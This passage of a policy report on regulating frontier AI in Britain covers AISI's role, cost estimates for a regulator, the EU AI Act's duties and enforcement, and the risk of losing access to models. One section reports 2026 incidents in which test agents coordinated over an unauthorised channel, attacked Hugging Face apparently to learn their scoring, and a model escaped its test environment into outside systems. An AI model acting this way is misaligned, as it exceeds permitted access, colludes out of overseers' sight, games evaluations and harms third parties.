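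The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be independent of ministers but not a regulator, and that it should improve the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers. Keeping AISI from becoming a regulator makes practical sense because developers now show it unreleased models and discuss weaknesses they have not fixed, and they would be more guarded if it could also fine them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

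A separate regulator advised by AISI would avoid much of this conflict. Cyber security already works roughly this way, with the National Cyber Security Centre giving technical advice and helping victims of attacks while other bodies enforce the rules. AISI would have a legal right to test models and would report its findings to the regulator, which would decide what to do about them. Developers might still not cooperate fully, knowing that the regulator would see the findings, but they could no longer refuse access.

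In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a regulator with a much wider purpose. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that a single independent statutory body would oversee AI companies, monitor harms and act as the main contact for anyone worried about how an organisation uses AI. It could write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations from the committee, including a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions.

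The committee wants to protect equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and its chair, Alex Sobel, said people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. Testing a frontier model for biological knowledge does not help a prisoner whom software has wrongly labelled as dangerous. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI to medicines, which do a lot of good but can also do a lot of damage, and which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator.

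The comparison with the MHRA is a good argument for specialist oversight, but a weaker one for a single regulator. The MHRA licenses products with a stated medical use, whereas AI affects nearly every job and public service. A single AI regulator would have to judge both face recognition in shops and agents that escape a laboratory. Everyday complaints would be far more common, and could take up the time of staff who should be preparing for a rare disaster.

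A small frontier regulator, advised by AISI, would probably handle the ten gaps better. Existing regulators, given more money, common powers and an ombudsman, could then protect people's rights. This would leave two systems to coordinate, and it would disappoint people who want one place to complain unless the ombudsman provided one.

### How much money there is now

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their expertise in AI. An equal split among 13 regulators would give each about £770,000. In May the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sum clearly insufficient and worried that regulators were badly under-resourced compared with the leading developers.

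| Body or purpose | Money |
|---|---|
| Regulators' AI expertise, announced February 2024 | £10m in total |
| EHRC, for all its work | £17.1m a year |
| AISI, 2025 | About £66m a year |
| AISI, extra money announced October 2026 | £120m |
| Ofcom, preparing for and starting online safety regulation | £169m expected by March 2025 |

The EHRC, which enforces equality law for the whole country, has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the human rights committee that the freeze was equivalent to a 35% cut. The budget is about a quarter of what AISI had in 2025.

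AISI's £120 million increase was part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. If ministers spread AISI's increase over three years, it would add £40 million a year, about 60% of AISI's 2025 budget. The money will pay for more research and testing but does not give AISI any legal powers.

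The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in 2023 that Ofcom had spent £56 million preparing for the Online Safety Act by March 2023, before the Act became law, and expected to spend another £113 million over the next two years. But that Act covers more than 100,000 online services, while a frontier AI law might cover ten companies. Ofcom's spending is therefore a better guide to the cost of the human rights committee's regulator than to the cost of a small frontier AI regulator.

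### How many people a frontier regulator would need

Invented but plausible workloads allow a rough estimate. Suppose the law covers ten developers that each release three major models a year. AISI does the technical testing from its own budget, and the regulator reviews the evidence, inspects companies and follows up incidents.

| Task | Assumption | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review evidence before release | 30 models, 20 person-weeks each | 600 |
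| Inspect developers | 10 inspections, 30 person-weeks each | 300 |
| Read incident reports | 200 reports, 1 person-week each | 200 |
| Investigate serious incidents | 10 cases, 40 person-weeks each | 400 |
| Total | | 1,500 |

If each specialist has 42 working weeks a year after holidays and training, the regulator needs about 36 specialists. With one lawyer, policy adviser, manager or support worker for each specialist, it would have 72 staff. At £150,000 a person, including pensions and office costs, they would cost £10.8 million a year. Another £5 million for computing and outside experts would bring the annual cost to about £16 million, slightly less than the EHRC's budget.

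The estimate is most sensitive to the number of models and the time each review takes. If developers released twice as many models and each review took twice as long, reviews alone would need 2,400 person-weeks, and the regulator would need about 158 staff. If spending on computing and experts also doubled, the regulator would cost roughly £34 million a year, still about half of AISI's 2025 budget. Court cases against very rich companies could add millions in a bad year.

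### Pay, expertise and who should pay

Hiring the 36 specialists may be harder than finding the £16 million. AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but leading AI companies can pay several times as much. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AISI's work has depended on access to talent and on companies' cooperation, and that the government must protect both.

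Better pay would not be very expensive overall. Doubling the cost of each specialist from £150,000 to £300,000 would raise the estimate by £5.4 million, or about a third. Ministers may find it awkward to pay an AI inspector much more than the Prime Minister earns, but failing to hire one could be worse. Specialists could also join for a few years, which would suit people who want to do public service without giving up an industry career.

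Movement between public bodies and AI companies brings conflicts of interest. In her September 2026 letter, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, raised the case of Matt Clifford, who planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from being shared. A regulator of frontier AI would need rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before its staff could work for a company they had inspected.

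Industry could fund the regulator through a levy, as financial firms fund the FCA. Ofcom's online safety fees apply to companies with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue, unless they earn less than £10 million of it in Britain. In the estimate above, an equal levy would cost each of the ten developers £1.6 million a year, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer to the smallest developers.

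With only ten companies paying, the regulator might hesitate to upset the largest. Parliament could reduce that risk by fixing the formula in law, so that no developer could negotiate its fee or withhold it during an investigation. A levy based on British revenue would raise little from a company that lets anyone download its model for free, even though its releases may need the most careful review. Other developers or the taxpayer would have to pay for those reviews. The Treasury would also have to fund the regulator at first, because it would need to hire staff before it could bill companies.

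## How does the EU AI Act turn similar promises into legal duties?

The EU already has a regulator with many of the powers Britain lacks. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. Since August 2026, EU officials have been able to demand information from a frontier developer, test its models and fine it. The Act covers any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so it binds most of the developers that made promises at Bletchley and Seoul.

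The Act has two main parts. One regulates particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for uses that put people at greater risk. The other regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, regardless of how customers use them. The summit commitments mostly correspond to the rules on models.

### Rules for uses of AI

The Act bans a few uses, such as most software that infers workers' emotions. It classes others as high-risk, including software for hiring, lending, education and policing, and safety components in products such as lifts. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The rules for chatbots and image generators are lighter, and mainly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. The Act adds no duties for most other software.

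In the earlier example of the refused loan, the lender's software would be high-risk in the EU, and the lender would have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. But these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for uses such as lending and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028. EU legislators delayed the rules because technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and they feared that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much.

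A developer that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A lender could therefore buy exempt software in November 2027 and use it for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

The same law also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards.

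### Duties on the developers of models

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, it must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The British government rejected a comparable duty when it overturned Baroness Kidron's copyright amendment in 2025.

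The heaviest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", one of the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps).

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models exceed the threshold:

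training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold.

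Computing power is only a starting point. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its computing power suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act, much as British ministers can with secondary legislation.

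The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming)
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

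These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Article 55 leaves details such as how much biological knowledge is too much, or what counts as adequate security, to documents that are easier to update.

### The code of practice

Most of that detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, which follows the pattern of the companies' own safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and keep each model's risk below that level. It must write a framework describing the process and a report showing how it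 applied the framework to each model.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories should continue with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones.

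Signatories must send the report to the Commission's AI Office before they put the model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. They have two days to report an incident in which a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other harms, according to the law firm BCLP. After first reporting an incident, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, then submit a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

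Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the four duties behind it are legally binding. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised that, for signatories, it would focus on checking whether they followed the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the duties in another adequate way.

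Signing the code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, however. Companies that follow official European standards are presumed to comply, but the Digital Omnibus confirms that the code gives no such "presumption of conformity". The AI Office could therefore accept that a developer had followed the code and still find that it had broken the Act.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nine of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments have signed at least the safety chapter. Zhipu.ai, Samsung and Naver are not on the list.

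Meta refused to sign the code, which it said restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice* quotes a post by Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who also complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta had signed the unenforceable Seoul commitments a year earlier, but it would not sign a code that a regulator would use to judge it.

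### What the AI Office can do

Developers of new models had legal duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, and if these do not provide enough information, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

The rules on access address the concern that a developer might give testers two days with an unfinished model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, with as much access as the company's own staff have. The company must not impose technical limits that get in the way of a proper evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any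 contracts the expert had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

These powers are far stronger than AISI's, but they depend on a link to the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations in September 2026, so the AI Office might have had no more right to test it than AISI did.

If a model breaks the rules, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. British MPs listed the lack of such a power as the seventh of their ten gaps.

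The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission must set each fine in proportion to the breach, and the company can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

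The limit on fines is well below Ofcom's 10% for online safety breaches, and also below the Act's own 7% for banned uses. A developer with enough to gain from launching first might still risk the fine, although an order to withdraw the model would remove much of the profit.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It can inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day.

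The AI Office needs expert staff to use these powers, and it does not have many. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is close to the rough estimate of 36 specialists for a British frontier regulator, which assumed that AISI would do the technical testing. The EU's team has to arrange its own evaluations and monitor how signatories follow the code.

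### Agents that escaped their tests

The AI Office's first serious challenge came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In the second incident, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

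Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to the providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control and AI that improves itself.

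The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officials also want to know whether the agents affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

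Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Some lawyers think it does not. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, identifies two relevant exclusions. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release from the Act, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

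The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. Under Recital 114, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market and manage its risks throughout its life.

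The two sets of provisions may be compatible. The Act could require a company that sells a model to show that it assessed the dangers that arose during development, but impose no duties on a company that never releases one. On that reading, the cases could depend on whether the models in the two tests were already on sale in the EU or went on sale later. A developer that had released a model would find it harder to rely on an exclusion for work done before release.

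The Commission might also point out that the research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. An agent that attacks a real company is acting outside the laboratory, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data, which does not describe an accident well.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter of the code, which also covers risks during development, so it could be awkward for them to argue that nobody expected them to contain a model under test. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities it excludes. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. If the companies win, the EU will have the same gap in its rules on training, internal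 use and containment that MPs found in Britain's.

### Which Seoul commitments became duties

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the Act one by one.

| Seoul commitment | What the Act requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the model to find dangers | Adversarial testing | Duty |
| Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Assessment of systemic risks, though its reach before release is in dispute | Mostly a duty |
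| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No fixed thresholds; the code asks companies to set their own | Voluntary |
| Use safeguards to keep risks down | Reduction of systemic risks | Duty |
| Stop if no safeguard is good enough | No automatic ban, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Partly a duty |
| Publish a safety framework | No general duty to publish one; the code asks for a summary where necessary | Voluntary |
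| Protect unreleased model weights | Adequate cybersecurity | Duty, subject to the same dispute |
| Share information about risks | Incident reports to the AI Office, but no duty to tell other companies | Partly a duty |
| Explain how outsiders test the model | The Commission can test it; other outside testing is in the code | Partly a duty |
| Reward people who report flaws | Nothing | Voluntary |
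| Label AI-generated sound and images | Machine-readable marking | Duty |
| Report publicly on abilities and limits | Documents for regulators and business customers, and a public summary of training content | Partly a duty |
| Research social risks and help with global problems | Nothing | Voluntary |

The EU made most of the practical safety work compulsory but left companies to set their own risk limits. A developer must reduce the risk that its model will help someone make a pathogen, but it makes the first decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can then demand the evidence, run its own tests and order the company to do more.

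The public may learn less from the Act than from the Seoul promises. Most of the required documents go to officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential, so outside researchers such as Wang and colleagues could not use them. But confidentiality lets a company describe a weakness to the AI Office without revealing it to criminals.

### One model under EU and British rules

Suppose an American developer with a turnover of €10 billion trains the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation and sells it in both the EU and Britain. The table shows how the law would apply to the model under the Act, under British law as it stood in December 2026, and under British law if the two proposals from 2023 had been enacted: a bill giving regulators a due regard duty, and the DPDI Bill.

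| Stage | EU AI Act | British law, December 2026 | With the 2023 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer plans the training | It notifies the Commission within two weeks | No notice | No notice |
| It tests for dangerous abilities | It must evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | It chooses what to test and whether AISI can take part | Same as current law |
| It launches the model | It needs documentation and, if it signed the code, must first send a report | No safety report | Same as current law |
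| The model causes a serious incident | It reports to the AI Office | No general duty to report AI incidents | Same as current law |
| It skipped the safety work | A fine of up to €300 million, and possibly an order to withdraw the model | No penalty for breaking a summit promise | Same as current law |

Neither of the 2023 proposals would have put a safety duty on the developer. The white paper's idea of a legal duty to report large models came closest to the EU's rules, but neither proposal included it.

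Even in the EU, the developer does not need permission to release a model. A signatory could release its model the day after sending its report, before anyone at the AI Office had read it, because the Act has no waiting period like the one Britain uses for company takeovers. The office can urgently block a release, but only if someone notices a problem in time.

Labour's abandoned testing law would have been stricter than the Act on this point. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office can ask for access to a particular model, but developers do not have to submit every new model to a state laboratory. The Act otherwise covers much more, including incident reports and security.

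### California and New York

American states have taken a lighter approach, letting developers write their own safety frameworks but requiring them to publish these and report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the digital payments news site The Paypers, describes the two main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

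The public can read the frameworks under California's law, which is an advantage over the EU's approach. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which more directly addresses the problem the AI Office now faces. Companies that operate in both places can combine the paperwork. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that draws on both the EU code and SB 53.

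The main weakness is that the fines are small. New York's can reach $1 million for a first violation. In the earlier invented example, a developer saved £40 million by skipping a test. A $1 million fine would not deter that developer, even if it were certain to be caught, so a law of this kind has to rely heavily on bad publicity and other legal action. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

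### Criticisms of the Act

Companies complain most about the cost and uncertainty of complying. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the code's detailed instructions on compliance and audits may conflict with how companies already organise such work, and that its criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear. Supporters can reply that much of the work is familiar, because the leading developers already write frameworks and model cards, and that a company that dislikes the code can comply in another way. Neither reply helps a developer that has two days to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Clearer examples from the AI Office would help it more than the freedom not to sign.

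Critics also object to the computing threshold because it measures how much computation went into training a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Better training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, while a harmless one may exceed it. The Commission can deal with part of this problem by designating smaller models or changing the threshold, but officials have to notice a smaller model before they can designate it. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in the July 2026 text. Its practical advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

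Bertuzzi reported that the American government has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline, although this means more work and perhaps closer scrutiny. The Act applies equally to Mistral, which is French, but American companies will bear most of the cost because most frontier developers are American. Some companies have also released products later in Europe than elsewhere.

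People who want stronger rules object that the Act still relies on companies to judge their own models. The code improves on the Seoul commitments by making companies set risk levels in advance and explain their decisions to a regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence standards worldwide. The code's effect on safety will depend on how often the AI Office disagrees with a developer and makes it change something. As of early December 2026, the office had not publicly fined a developer or ordered a model off the market under these rules.

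Opponents of a British statute can also point to the EU's delays. The EU could not prepare the standards in time and amended its law before the high-risk rules had begun. The opponents' warning about legislating too early was reasonable for those rules, which cover many industries and rely on authorities in 27 countries. The rules on frontier models cover far fewer companies and have one main enforcer. They took effect on schedule, only three weeks after experts finished the accompanying code.

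## Could Britain legislate alone without losing access to the best models?

Few developers would give up the EU's market of about 450 million people to avoid its AI Act, but ministers worry that they could do without Britain's market of about 69 million. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this case on the BBC on 6 December 2026. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as fearing that Britain might take "a legal step" and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law alone. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. He thought that having rules but no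 developers to regulate would be as bad as having all the developers but no rules.

Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials also worry a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. That access helps the government learn what a new model can do before criminals find out.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign carmakers and drug companies already accept British safety rules as a condition of selling there, although Parliament has no authority over their factories. Reynolds's objection is mostly about how companies would respond to those terms.

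A single government can pass binding rules for AI developers, as China and the state of California already have. But China has strong developers of its own, and the main American chatbots are not officially available there, while California is home to most of the leading American companies. Britain has less to bargain with than either, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### How often companies have skipped Britain

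The best evidence on lost access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the US. When one arrived late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

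Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26), so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count models affected in both markets twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

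Reynolds is therefore right that companies sometimes hold back products because of British law. But Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the same day as Americans. Delays also became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 no model publicly released in the US came late to either market.

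British and EU data protection laws are similar, yet the EU missed more model releases. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If GovAI is right, early guidance on what the regulator expects might reduce the delays caused by a British AI law.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data ended. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers.

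The 7% figure cannot predict how companies would react to a British regulator that could stop a release on safety grounds, because no European regulator had a comparable power over frontier models during the study. A company might accept paperwork but avoid a country whose officials could keep its main product off the market for months. The effect could also be smaller than that of data protection law, because a safety test does not require a company to rebuild a model trained on the wrong data. The reasons in the study also come from public sources, which may reflect what companies wanted regulators to hear.

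Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. This is sensible, and ministers could do it while still writing a law.

### When would a developer leave?

A developer that cared only about money would stay in Britain if its profit there exceeded the cost that the law added:

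stay if UK profit > added cost of compliance + expected loss from blocked releases

As an invented example, suppose a large developer makes £200m a year in Britain and a smaller one makes £40m. Meeting a new British law from scratch would cost either company £60m a year for tests, security and staff. If the company already meets EU or Californian rules, it has done most of this work, and the British law would add only £15m a year.

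Now suppose the regulator can also block a model, and each company expects a 10% chance each year of losing half its British profit this way. The expected annual loss is £10m for the large developer and £2m for the smaller one.

| British law | Large developer's remaining profit | Smaller developer's remaining profit |
|---|---|---|
| Company starts from scratch | £140m, so it stays | –£20m, so it leaves |
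| Company already meets EU or Californian rules | £185m, so it stays | £25m, so it stays |
| As above, and Britain can block a release | £175m, so it stays | £23m, so it stays |
| As above, and a British block spreads abroad | –£125m, so it leaves | –£37m, so it leaves |

The EU and California have therefore made it easier for Britain to legislate, because the smaller developer would leave if Britain acted first but stay if it followed them. But the saving depends on how Parliament writes the law. CSIS found that frontier rules around the world are converging in outline but still differ on key definitions and scope. If Britain accepted a safety report written for the EU, the added cost might stay near £15m. If it insisted on its own definition of a frontier model, its own tests and its own deadlines, the cost would rise back towards £60m.

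A power to block releases gives companies little reason to leave Britain as long as the block applies only there. A company that left would give up all its British profit to avoid a small chance of losing half of it.

The last row of the table is different because a British decision could have consequences elsewhere. If a regulator announced that a model could help terrorists, other governments might ban it and customers might cancel their contracts. The example assumes that this would cost the large developer £3bn and the smaller one £600m. A 10% chance of this happening adds £300m and £60m to their expected losses, so both would do better to avoid the British regulator. The wider reaction is good for the public if the regulator is right about the danger, but if it is wrong, the company loses a large sum because of one country's mistake.

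Companies also have options between full compliance and leaving, such as launching in Britain a few weeks late or selling only older models there. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data, but it kept selling phones. When Britain's competition authority blocked Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023, the EU approved it the following month, but Microsoft still changed the deal and won British approval. However, a takeover has to be settled for the whole world, whereas a developer can switch off a model in a single country.

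Reynolds's objection is stronger if we also count the harm to Britain. The large developer would lose £200m, which it might hardly notice, but British hospitals and power companies could lose the tools they use to find security flaws, while foreign attackers kept theirs. Even a small chance of that could outweigh the benefits of a badly designed law.

Some developers have made the threat to leave less believable by asking governments to act. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted. Burnham told MPs in November that people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, according to the transcript Byrne published. These developers may not have had a British regulator in mind.

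### Losing access without a British law

A US licensing requirement, not British regulation, caused the most serious loss of access so far. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries had no warning and waited until 1 July for the United States to lift the controls, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

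AISI also lost early access to new models in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from it. The institute got its access back after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote. Britain had no AI regulator for the companies to fear, so avoiding legislation had not made access secure. The officials' worry about legislating may still be reasonable, because a hostile law could make such interruptions longer or more frequent.

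A British statute might not have helped in September, because an American company will usually obey its own government before Britain's. If British law had made AISI's tests a condition of sale, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to keep their new models from British customers, as well as from AISI, until the American government had finished with them. An Act could avoid this by letting ministers waive the tests when a foreign government caused the delay, but the American government could then bring about a waiver whenever it liked by causing a delay.

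In a paper described by the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. They compare the problem to satellite navigation, where fear that the United States might deny its allies GPS led Europe to build its own system. Such a guarantee could cover AISI's testing as well as ordinary customers. If the United States were willing to give one, it would address Reynolds's concern more directly than a decision not to legislate.

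### How far British law can reach

Parliament can make laws for companies based abroad. Data protection law already applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour. Enforcing such laws is harder. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million for collecting pictures of British people. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In 2025, after three years of argument over jurisdiction, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply. A frontier AI law would need to clearly define what connects a developer to Britain, such as selling a model to British customers.

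American courts do not generally enforce other countries' fines, so a British regulator would have to collect from a company's assets in Britain or restrict its business there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have London offices and many British customers, so a regulator would have some leverage over them. If a developer has no office and few customers in Britain, the law could bind those customers instead, as the government's proposed powers over risky technology suppliers would.

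Parliament could bar a developer from selling a model in Britain unless it showed how it had tested the model in California, but British inspectors could not enter the Californian laboratory to check. The condition would not cover a model that no one offered in Britain, even though an agent that escaped from an American test could attack a British hospital. Reynolds's argument here is stronger than his claim about losing access, because no British law can fully control a danger that starts abroad.

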